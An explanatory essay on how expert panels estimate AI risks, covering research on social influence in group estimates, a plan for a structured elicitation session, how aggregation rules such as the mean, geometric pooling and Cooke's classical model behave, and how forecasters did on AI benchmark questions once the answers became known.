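Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and answer 60, 80, 140 and 160. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 1,800, and the variance of their estimates is 1,700. They then see the average and each moves halfway towards it, to 85, 95, 125 and 135. The average individual squared error falls to 525 and the variance to 425. The group's average is still 110, although every estimate is now closer to the true value and to the other estimates.

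Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found something similar in the laboratory. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers they saw the group's average, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing.

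When students saw others' answers, their own answers converged sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also tended to move from the middle of the group's range towards its edge, and the students became more confident. A narrow final range in a Delphi report is therefore not necessarily a sign of accuracy.

In that experiment, people saw numbers but no reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students make a private estimate for each question, discuss it for 90 seconds in an online chat in groups of eight to ten, and then make a second private estimate. The second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion didn't improve significantly on any question.

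Gürçay and colleagues also reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measure of accuracy and found that social influence had helped there too. The two teams may disagree less than this suggests, because Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individuals, whereas Lorenz and colleagues were mainly interested in the error of the group. In the example of the four people, only the individual errors shrank. But Gürçay and colleagues also found that, on most questions, the most accurate members changed their estimates less than the others did, which could improve the average by pulling the group towards them.

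Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, measured the group average directly. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight again in private.

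The researchers analysed 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had an error 49% lower than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. Averages improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the lower error. Opinions moved closer together within each group while the groups moved further apart, so averaging across several groups was especially useful.

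Averages of the private revised estimates were, overall, more accurate than averages of the answers the groups had agreed on, though this varied by question. This favours ending with private answers, as IDEA does, but it isn't strong evidence against SHELF, since these groups had one minute and no trained facilitator.

In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested gatherings of 22 to 212 people at science fairs in 11 French towns. Participants talked with the people sitting around them. On factual questions, this either improved the pooled answer or made no difference. Other participants answered ethical questions, such as how much compensation someone should receive for losing a little finger at work. These questions were a control, because Mercier and Claidière didn't expect discussion to move the answers in any consistent direction.

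Discussion did less well in Dalkey's earlier experiments. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 factual questions, half through discussion and half through anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people first saw a summary of the group's answers, which improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then talked in groups of two or three, which improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

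Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. One person can gain a great deal of influence in a conversation. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, whether this improves the group's estimate depends on how many members' estimates are on the same side of the group's average as the truth.

Suppose 20 panellists estimate what share of scam calls with a cloned voice succeed. Fourteen say 5% and six say 40%, so the average is 15.5%. A randomly chosen dominant speaker has a 70% chance of pulling the group in the right direction if the true share is 10%, but only a 30% chance if it is 20%. Becker and colleagues found this pattern in experimental data, where exchanging numbers alone had a steadier effect. Organisers can't calculate the chance beforehand, because they would need to know the true share, but they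 can limit how much any one person influences the result.

Choosing panellists whose confidence matches their knowledge also makes discussion safer. Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers, who study group judgement, told Knowledge at Wharton that the best teams consist of self-aware people.

These effects may not carry over in full to AI risk. Most of the participants were students or members of the public, and someone in a group may partly remember the height of the Eiffel Tower, whereas nobody can recall the probability of an AI catastrophe. But participants in a follow-up experiment by Navajas and colleagues said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. Later studies from Navajas's group, which Stafford describes in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, attribute the benefit to groups breaking a problem into parts. That could help an AI panel if its members know about different parts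 of the problem, but it won't help much if they all lack knowledge of the same part.

### A half-day session for 20 people

The plan below for rating six AI risks combines IDEA's private estimates with the small discussion groups that worked well for Navajas and colleagues. It needs four facilitators with no stake in the result and someone to plot the answers.

| Minutes | Step | Problem it addresses |
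|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Definitions, evidence and a practice question | People answering different questions |
| 30–70 | Private first estimates with brief reasons | Herding, and anchoring on others' numbers |
| 70–85 | Break while the organisers plot the answers | |
| 85–145 | Risks 1 to 3: display, discussion, private second estimates | Dominance and pressure to conform |
| 145–155 | Break | |
| 155–215 | Risks 4 to 6, in the same way | Dominance and pressure to conform |
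| 215–240 | Written reasons and a last check of the figures | Changes that nobody can explain later |

A week beforehand, the organisers send out an evidence pack. It defines each risk as an event, such as a hospital in the panel's country reporting during 2028 that a patient died after staff followed wrong advice from an AI system. It also includes comparable past cases, relevant test results and the best evidence on each side. It leaves out other people's probability estimates, because panellists would anchor on them. The panel spends the first half hour checking whether everyone reads the definitions the same way. *Risk, uncertainty, decision and stakeholders* (Barons, 2025) gives "health effects" as an example of a phrase that can seem clear until people have to use it.

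For each risk, panellists privately give a lowest, highest and best-guess probability. They also rate from 1 to 5 how severe the harm would be if the event happened. That makes 24 figures in 40 minutes, or 100 seconds each, so anyone who hasn't read the pack will be guessing. Half the panel should work through the risks in reverse order, so that panellists don't all rate the same risk last, when they are most tired.

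The panel then splits into four tables of five, with a mix of backgrounds at each, and spends 20 minutes on each risk. Everyone first looks at a plot of all 20 answers, without names, for two minutes. At each table, the people with the lowest and highest estimates then have three minutes each to explain them. Explaining an estimate aloud reveals whose it is, so they can have the facilitator read out their written reasons instead.

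Starting with the highest and lowest estimates lets the minority be heard before the group begins to treat the middle of the plot as the correct answer. It also quickly exposes misunderstandings, because someone with an unusual estimate may have misread the question, though they may also know something the others don't. Eight minutes of open discussion follow, in which the facilitator asks the table to break the risk into steps and find the one they disagree about. Panelists spend the last four minutes making second estimates in private.

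Separate tables also let the organisers compare discussions. If the four tables had similar averages at first but end up at 5%, 6%, 7% and 25%, the organisers should find out what happened at the fourth. Someone there may have known an important fact, or may just have been persuasive. A single discussion among all 20 people would have given the organisers no other result to compare.

At the end, panellists write down what changed their minds, or why nothing did. Barons recommends recording the reasoning behind judgements, which is especially useful here. If the panel's average falls from 12% to 8%, readers will want to know whether panellists learned about a safeguard or deferred to a professor. The organisers should publish both sets of estimates with the reasons.

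None of this does much about motivational bias, where people shade their answers to get the result they want. An employee of an AI company and a campaigner can both see that a high rating might lead to regulation. Private answers may make shading easier. Hanea told Vorbach that organisers can reduce the problem by asking experts for inputs to a model, so that they cannot work out how their figures will affect the result. That isn't possible when the panel rates whole risks, but organisers can at least ask people to declare their interests.

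Speed has other drawbacks. Eight minutes of open discussion among five people gives each person about a minute and a half. Dalkey's discussion groups, also of five, had roughly half an hour per question, for questions about facts in an almanac. In half a day, panellists can't check a source, ask a colleague or sleep on an argument. The session also excludes anyone who isn't free at that time, possibly including the nurses and regulators the organisers worked hardest to recruit. One remedy is to keep the questionnaire open for another week, without a live display, so that panellists can revise their answers in private and those who missed the session can read the reasons and add their own estimates. The organisers should report estimates from those who missed the session separately, since these people read the arguments but couldn't question anyone.

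## How separate judgements are combined into one score

After the session, the organisers have 20 private estimates of each risk, but most readers will want one figure. An aggregation rule combines the estimates into one number or distribution. Several rules are reasonable, and the choice between them can decide whether a risk looks acceptable.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that, within five years, an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut power to a major city for a day. Their estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. A regulator demands extra safeguards if the chance is above 5%. The mean of the five estimates is 10.7%, the median is 2%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.6%. The regulator will demand safeguards if the panel's organisers report the mean, but not if they report either of the others.

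### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. Organisers who trust some experts more than others can use weights that add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Statisticians call averaging judgements the linear opinion pool. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), it is the most common rule in many fields and often beats more complex rules, which tend to overfit past data. The 21% estimate from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study is also a mean.

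If the number of experts is even, the median is the mean of the middle two answers.

For the geometric mean of odds, organisers first convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. They multiply the odds, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (0.00503 × 0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.667)^(1/5) = 0.0378

pooled probability = 0.0378 / 1.0378 = 3.6%

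This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so statisticians call it the logarithmic pool.

For rare events, the mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The expert who said 40% contributes 8 of the 10.7 percentage points. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very low answers. If the most sceptical expert had said one in a million instead of one in 200, the mean would be 10.6% and the median would still be 2%, but the geometric mean would fall from 3.6% to 0.7%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other four experts said, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect". Organisers can prevent this by setting a minimum answer, but then the result depends on the minimum they choose.

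Removing one expert has these effects:

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Without 0.5% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Without 1% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 4.99% |
| Without 2% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Without 10% | 10.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Without 40% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The median is stable when an extreme answer becomes more extreme, but here it triples if either of the two experts with the lowest estimates is removed, because nobody gave an answer between 2% and 10%. All three averages would have been below the regulator's limit without the expert who said 40%, and above it without the one who said 0.5%. One person matters less on a larger panel, but a table like this takes minutes to make and shows readers how much the figure depends on any one expert.

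Another option is to drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest, which gives 4.3%, just under the limit. This is a version of the trimmed pool described in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field.

### What each rule preserves

Unlike the other two, the mean always gives results that add up. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean for each event is 33.3%, and the three means add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each event, which adds up to only 97%. The median is 25% for each event, which adds up to only 75%.

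Organisers can rescale the geometric means of panellists' probabilities to add up to 100%, but then the estimate for one event depends on how they divided up the others. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that the geometric pool of two people's opinions can only be defined over a specified set of alternatives. Suppose two panellists both give a catastrophe 20%. One gives minor harm 70% and moderate harm 10%, and the other reverses these figures. If the organisers ask only about "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the pooled chance of catastrophe is 20%. If they pool over all three outcomes and rescale, it is 27%. This could easily happen with a severity scale that has several levels.

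*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem that explains why the mean avoids this. The theorem sets two requirements. The group's probability for an event may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and when all members hold identical opinions, the group must hold them too. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools, which are weighted averages of the members' probabilities, meet both requirements.

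The theorem also rules out giving each expert more weight on their own subject. Suppose a virologist thinks there is a 60% chance that the next major AI-assisted attack will be biological, and a security engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be a cyberattack. If the organisers take each estimate only from the expert in that field, the two chances add up to 120%.

The mean can still mislead when organisers apply it to each step of a risk separately. Suppose an attack needs two steps to succeed, and two experts both regard the steps as independent. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, and the other gives them 90% and 10%, so each gives the whole attack a 9% chance. If the organisers average each step first and then multiply, they get 50% × 50% = 25%. This happens because averaging does not preserve independence between events, as Dietrich and List describe. Geometric and multiplicative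 pools generally don't preserve it either.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether new information is applied before or after the estimates are combined. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 40%, and then a published test result triples the odds for both of them. If they update first, their estimates become 2.9% and 66.7%, with an arithmetic mean of 34.8%. If the organisers take the arithmetic mean first and then update it, they get 43.6%. The geometric mean is 19.8% in either order. Dietrich and List note that when the order matters, someone can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose a fact.

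### Shared and separate evidence

All three averages fall within the range of the answers, but the combined evidence sometimes justifies a number outside it. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of two sources that both start at 50%, see independent evidence and arrive at 80%. Any average of their answers is 80%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 94%, because each multiplies the odds by four.

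The right rule therefore depends on why panellists agree or disagree. Dietrich and List favour the geometric mean when all panellists have the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplying when each has private information. Tammet and colleagues show that the arithmetic mean is exactly right when only one of several cases applies and each report is weighted by the chance that its case is the true one. An organiser who thinks that one of the five experts understands power grids, but has no idea which, should therefore report the arithmetic mean, 10.7%.

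Multiplying requires a shared starting probability, or prior, written here as π:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) × ((1 − π)/π)^(n−1)

The five experts' estimates combine to about one in 13 million with a prior of 50%, but to 31% with a prior of 2%. This is because an expert who moved from 50% to 1% must have seen strong evidence against the attack, whereas one who moved from 2% to 1% has seen very little, and one who moved from 2% to 40% has seen strong evidence for it. Few AI panels could use this formula responsibly, because nobody records the prior and the experts have mostly read the same papers. Panellists share even more of their evidence after a Delphi or IDEA discussion, in which they exchange reasons.

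Extremising is a milder correction. Organisers take the geometric mean of the odds and raise it to a power γ greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue for such adjustments because a weighted average does not behave as if it combines the forecasters' separate information. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds that random errors tend to push a mean towards 50%, since someone whose best estimate is 2% has far more room to err upwards than downwards. This distortion does not affect the median.

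For a rare risk, extremising lowers the estimate. With γ = 1.5, the experts' 3.6% becomes 0.7%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, for one type of pool, that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm. Extremising can still harm if the experts are overconfident. Tammet and colleagues show that when two experts have independent evidence but both report log-odds twice as large as their own evidence justifies, the plain geometric mean is exactly right, so extremising would make the estimate worse.

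Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two estimates, the mean, the geometric mean and the product of the odds fall on the same side of 50%. A check of only whether forecasts were on the correct side of 50% would therefore find no difference between the rules. But the choice of rule matters to regulators who worry about catastrophes, because they will set limits far below 50%, where the rules often give different results.

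### Averaging whole distributions

When the question is about a quantity, each expert gives a distribution instead of a single probability. Suppose two experts estimate how many days a hospital would need to recover from an AI-assisted ransomware attack. The first gives a median of 20 days with a 90% range of 10 to 30, and the second gives a median of 50 days with a 90% range of 40 to 60.

A linear pool mixes the two distributions. If both are bell curves, the mixture has two humps and a 90% range of about 12 to 58 days. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two 5% points, of the two medians and so on, which gives a median of 35 days and a 90% range of 25 to 45. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that quantile averages are narrower than linear pools and keep the shape of the experts' distributions when those shapes match. In this example the narrowness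 is misleading, because the new median is outside both experts' ranges and readers could not tell from the published curve that the experts disagreed.

Linear pools may be underconfident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof that any nontrivial mixture of two calibrated distributions is uncalibrated, and *Forecast combinations* explains that disagreement between experts widens the mixture. This extra width can help if each expert's own range is too narrow, which is common.

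The two hospital experts' bell curves are equally wide, so a logarithmic pool would give the same result as quantile averaging. In other cases, a logarithmic pool can be too wide. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, one person sees a coin land heads in 70 of 100 tosses and another sees heads in 30 of a different 100. If they started with the same prior, the logarithmic pool of their beliefs about the coin's bias matches what they would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but understates how much evidence they have.

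### Cooke's classical model

Organisers can also base the weights on a test. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, which Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in detail in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. For each calibration question, experts give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value they think it has a 95% chance of falling below. These values form four intervals, and if an expert is well calibrated, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run.

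Suppose ten calibration questions, all about percentages, have the true answers 12, 30, 38, 46, 48, 52, 54, 63, 71 and 86. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that Expert A gives the figures 20, 50 and 80 for every question, and Expert B gives 45, 50 and 55.

| | Below the 5% figure | 5% figure to median | Median to 95% figure | Above the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected out of ten | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
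| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The calibration score measures how far the observed shares s are from the expected shares p. The formula, also given in TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores*, is

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

calibration score = 1 − F(2 × m × I)

where m is the number of questions and F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For A, 2 × 10 × I is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. For B, it is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018.

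The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, it compares the probabilities in the four intervals with the share r of the whole scale that each interval covers:

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

A's intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the scale from 0 to 100, so the information score is 0.23. B's cover 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, which gives 1.76. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is 0.19 for A and 0.003 for B. After scaling, A gets 98% of the weight and B gets only 2%, because B was so often wrong, even though B's information score is nearly eight times A's.

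Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude B's opinion. In the optimised version, the organisers try different cut-offs, score each resulting weighted average on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that does best. They then use the weights in a linear pool for the questions they care about.

Experts may object to getting no weight, but by taking part they have agreed in advance to accept the method. Cooke calls this agreement on procedure "rational consensus". The panellists may still disagree about the answer.

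The weights look more precise than they are. With ten questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall into an interval. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who scores 0.83 with one who gives the same outer limits but differs in four medians, each exactly equal to the true answer. The second expert scores only 0.39 because of how the method counts exact hits. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences, but if the two experts' information scores were equal, the first would get about twice the weight of the second. Low scores are also normal. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05.

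Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the chi-squared test assumes the calibration questions are independent. Suppose a panel predicts next quarter's scores on ten AI benchmarks, and a company then releases an unexpectedly strong model. All ten scores may exceed the experts' estimates, and well-calibrated experts will look incompetent because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. By Calleo's baseline estimates, the 18 to 21 questions in each of three real social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

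Past results have mostly favoured performance weights over equal weights for expressing uncertainty, but AI panels may have trouble using them. Hanea and Nane say that the model for calculating these weights, in its usual form, is for continuous quantities, such as days of disruption or numbers of attacks. A version for probabilities of single events exists, but it has rarely been used and needs many more calibration questions. Panels that rate harms from 1 to 5 can't use the model.

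### Averaging and multiplying ratings

Averaging ratings treats every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose three panellists rate risk X at 4 for severity, while two rate risk Y at 5 and one rates it at 1. The means are 4.0 and 3.7, so X looks worse. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, level 4 losses end at 10 billion dollars and level 5 losses start at 100 billion. The panel's average loss is therefore at most 10 billion for X and at least 67 billion for Y.

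The labels cause this reversal. If the organisers had called the top level 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels would be the same, but the means would be 4.0 for X and 7.0 for Y. The median rating is 4 for X and the top level for Y, whatever the top level is called. No relabelling that keeps the levels in order can reverse a ranking by means if every panellist rates one risk at least as high as the other. Otherwise, organisers should publish how many people chose each level.

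Many organisations go further and multiply a likelihood rating by a severity rating, often in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Suppose likelihood level 2 means 20% to 40% and level 5 means more than 80%. A risk with a 90% chance of causing a loss of 50 million dollars, rated 3 for severity, scores 5 × 3 = 15. A risk with a 35% chance of causing a loss of 100 billion dollars, rated 5 for severity, scores 2 × 5 = 10. But the expected losses are 45 million and 35 billion dollars, so the risk with the lower score is almost 800 times larger.

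A matrix can still rank a smaller risk above a larger one when both scales have equal steps. Suppose each likelihood level covers 20 percentage points and each severity level covers 20 million dollars. A 41% chance of losing 41 million dollars is rated 3 on both scales and scores 9. A 39% chance of losing 79 million dollars is rated 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, and scores 8. The first risk scores higher, but its expected loss is 17 million dollars, compared with 31 million for the second. This time the error comes from sorting numbers into bands, which gives 41% and 59% the same likelihood rating.

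In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

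One partial fix is to make each step on both scales a tenfold increase and add the ratings instead of multiplying them. Ratings of 1 and 5 then represent roughly the same expected loss as ratings of 3 and 3, and both pairs add up to 6, whereas multiplying would give 5 and 9. A single rating on either scale can still hide differences of up to tenfold. If panellists can give probabilities and loss amounts directly, organisers have little reason to convert them to ratings and back.

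### Agreement and accuracy

Organisers of rating panels often want to report consensus as well as an average. They commonly declare consensus when a set share of the panel, such as 75%, gives a rating of 4 or 5, or when the middle half of the ratings are within one point of each other. These thresholds are conventions, and on small panels chance often determines whether a harm meets them. If 70% of all suitable experts would rate a harm 4 or 5, a random panel of 20 has about a 42% chance of reaching the 75% threshold.

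A consensus threshold can also hide a minority with relevant knowledge, such as the only panellists who have seen a harm happen. If four such panellists rate the harm at 5 and the other 16 rate it at 2, 80% of the panel agree exactly and the middle half of the ratings has no spread.

But even complete agreement says little about accuracy if the panellists share their mistakes. Suppose that each person's error consists of a part that everyone shares and a part of their own, and that the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance σ². Then, for n panellists,

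spread of their answers = σ√(1 − ρ)

typical error of their mean = σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With 20 panellists and no shared error, the spread of their ratings is σ and the typical error of the mean is 0.22σ. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, the spread falls by more than half, to 0.45σ, but the typical error of the mean rises about fourfold, to 0.90σ.

Burgman and colleagues describe a serious mistake that British modellers shared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The modellers advised protecting vulnerable people by "cocooning" them, but their models left out the risk from agency staff who worked in several care homes. More than 20,000 people in care homes later died of the virus. One of the modellers said afterwards that plenty of people could have told them about this risk if they had asked. Averaging more modellers' estimates would not have helped, because they lacked someone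 who knew how care homes worked.

### Combining beliefs and combining values

When a panel estimates a probability, the aim is to get the answer right, so an expert with better judgement should count for more. Dietrich and List contrast this epistemic aim with the procedural aim of representing everyone fairly, which might require equal weights. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. Questions about what a government should do may have no correct answer, which leaves the procedural aim as the main one.

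Value judgements are harder to combine mathematically. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about rules for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank any two options based only on how members rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's preferences always prevail, meets these conditions.

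Even with only three panellists and three policies, a majority may prefer another policy to whichever one the organisers report as the winner. Suppose one panellist ranks licensing first, liability second and disclosure third. Another ranks liability first, disclosure second and licensing third. The last ranks disclosure first, licensing second and liability third. Two of the three then prefer licensing to liability, two prefer liability to disclosure, and two prefer disclosure to licensing.

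Yes-or-no votes on facts can produce a similar contradiction. Suppose a harm requires both a capable AI model and a willing attacker. One panellist says yes to both, one says yes only to the model, and one says yes only to the attacker. Each condition gets two yes votes, but two of the three panellists deny that the harm will occur. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017) shows that the same kinds of requirements that lead to linear averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for preferences and for yes-or-no judgements. This is a good reason to ask panels for probabilities when the question is factual.

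Organisers can avoid Arrow's result by asking for ratings of policies instead of rankings, but then they must assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's. They must also decide how to weight groups. If eight engineers rate a rule at 4 and four patients rate it at 1, the mean per person is 3.0, but the mean of the two groups is 2.5. If a rule needs a 3 to pass, the result depends on whether fairness means giving equal weight to each person or to each group. Calibration questions can't settle this, because being good at predicting cyberattacks doesn't entitle anyone to a greater say in how many a society should tolerate.

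It therefore makes sense to combine probabilities by one rule and values by another before putting the two results together. But this can produce a recommendation that every panellist would reject. Suppose one panellist gives a harm a 1% chance and a severity of 100 units, while another gives it a 50% chance and a severity of 2. Both expect a harm of 1 unit, so both would reject a safeguard that costs 5 units. But the average probability is 25.5% and the average severity is 51, so the pooled expected harm is about 13 units and the organisers would recommend the safeguard. The panellists' agreement was partly a coincidence, since they disagreed about both probability and severity, and a decision-maker would need to see all four numbers to know that.

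## How panels have done when the answer became known

Someone has to compare a panel's estimates with the truth to find out whether they were accurate, even if a good aggregation rule was used to combine them. Nobody can yet do this for AI catastrophes, but researchers have scored expert panels on hundreds of calibration questions in other fields, and in 2025 they scored a few dozen forecasts about AI, energy and weapons. There is more evidence from other fields, but the forecasts about AI are closer to what a risk panel has to judge.

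### Do performance weights work on new questions?

In Cooke's classical model, experts who do well on calibration questions get more weight. Clemen objected in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) that supporters had tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours the weights even if they are worthless. If five experts guess at random on ten questions, one will do best by luck. An average weighted towards that person will probably beat a plain average on those ten questions, but it will have no advantage on an eleventh.

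Clemen therefore set aside one calibration question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and checked the weighted answer on the question left out. Across 14 past studies, performance weights beat equal weights in nine. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time, so this was weak evidence that performance weights are better. Cooke replied that the test was biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, which gives the expert more weight on the very question they got wrong.

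In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reduced this problem by setting aside a fifth of the questions instead of a single one. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing them, and they averaged the results over all such splits. They examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies on the questions used to set the weights. On the questions left out, they did better in 26, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

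"Winning" here means having a higher product of the calibration and information scores. On the questions left out, performance-weighted panels had about 75% of the calibration score of equally weighted panels but about twice the information score, so their product was about 1.5 times as high. An engineer choosing between two flood defences may welcome the narrower ranges, but a regulator worried about a rare catastrophe could reasonably prefer equal weights, which give wider and better calibrated ranges.

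Weighting experts by performance only makes sense if some experts are better than others. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested whether the differences between experts are just chance. They shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, each with a random panellist's answer to each question. If luck explained the differences, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In a companion paper covering 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, the same researchers rejected chance as the explanation at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion. Those levels partly reflect the amount of data, and don't mean that the gaps between experts are huge.

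Cooke co-wrote all of these tests of his own method except Clemen's, so more tests by sceptics would be valuable. The questions also came from the experts' own fields and had numerical answers. Researchers could test an AI panel this way on something like monthly ransomware losses, where data keep arriving, but not on an event that has never happened.

### Choosing experts by reputation

Organisers who don't set a test have to choose panellists by their publications, job titles and recommendations. To examine whether reputation predicts accuracy, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and reported the results in *Expert Status and Performance*. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance.

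Given this result, an organiser with 20 qualified candidates has little reason to prefer the most famous five. The comparison included only experts, so it doesn't show that knowledge is useless.

Asking experts for a second estimate and averaging the results seem to help more. In the Great Barrier Reef study by Hemming and colleagues, 76 participants worked in eight groups. Their judgements improved between the first and second rounds of the IDEA protocol, partly because discussion cleared up ambiguous wording. Pooled group estimates were almost always better than those of individuals. However, participants could discuss data from monitoring programmes and years of past readings. An AI panel may gain as much from clearing up the wording but much less from sharing data.

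### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known test on questions closer to AI risk began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They deliberated in four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the end of the century.

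By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some of these questions were about four AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

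| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so four independent results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results stem from the same advances in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the average ratio for one question, only about 3 to 1,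 is a better guide. Calleo's warning about calibration questions that share a cause applies here too.

Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was 3.50 dollars per kilogram among experts and 4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was 7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the AI benchmarks but less accurate about climate technology.

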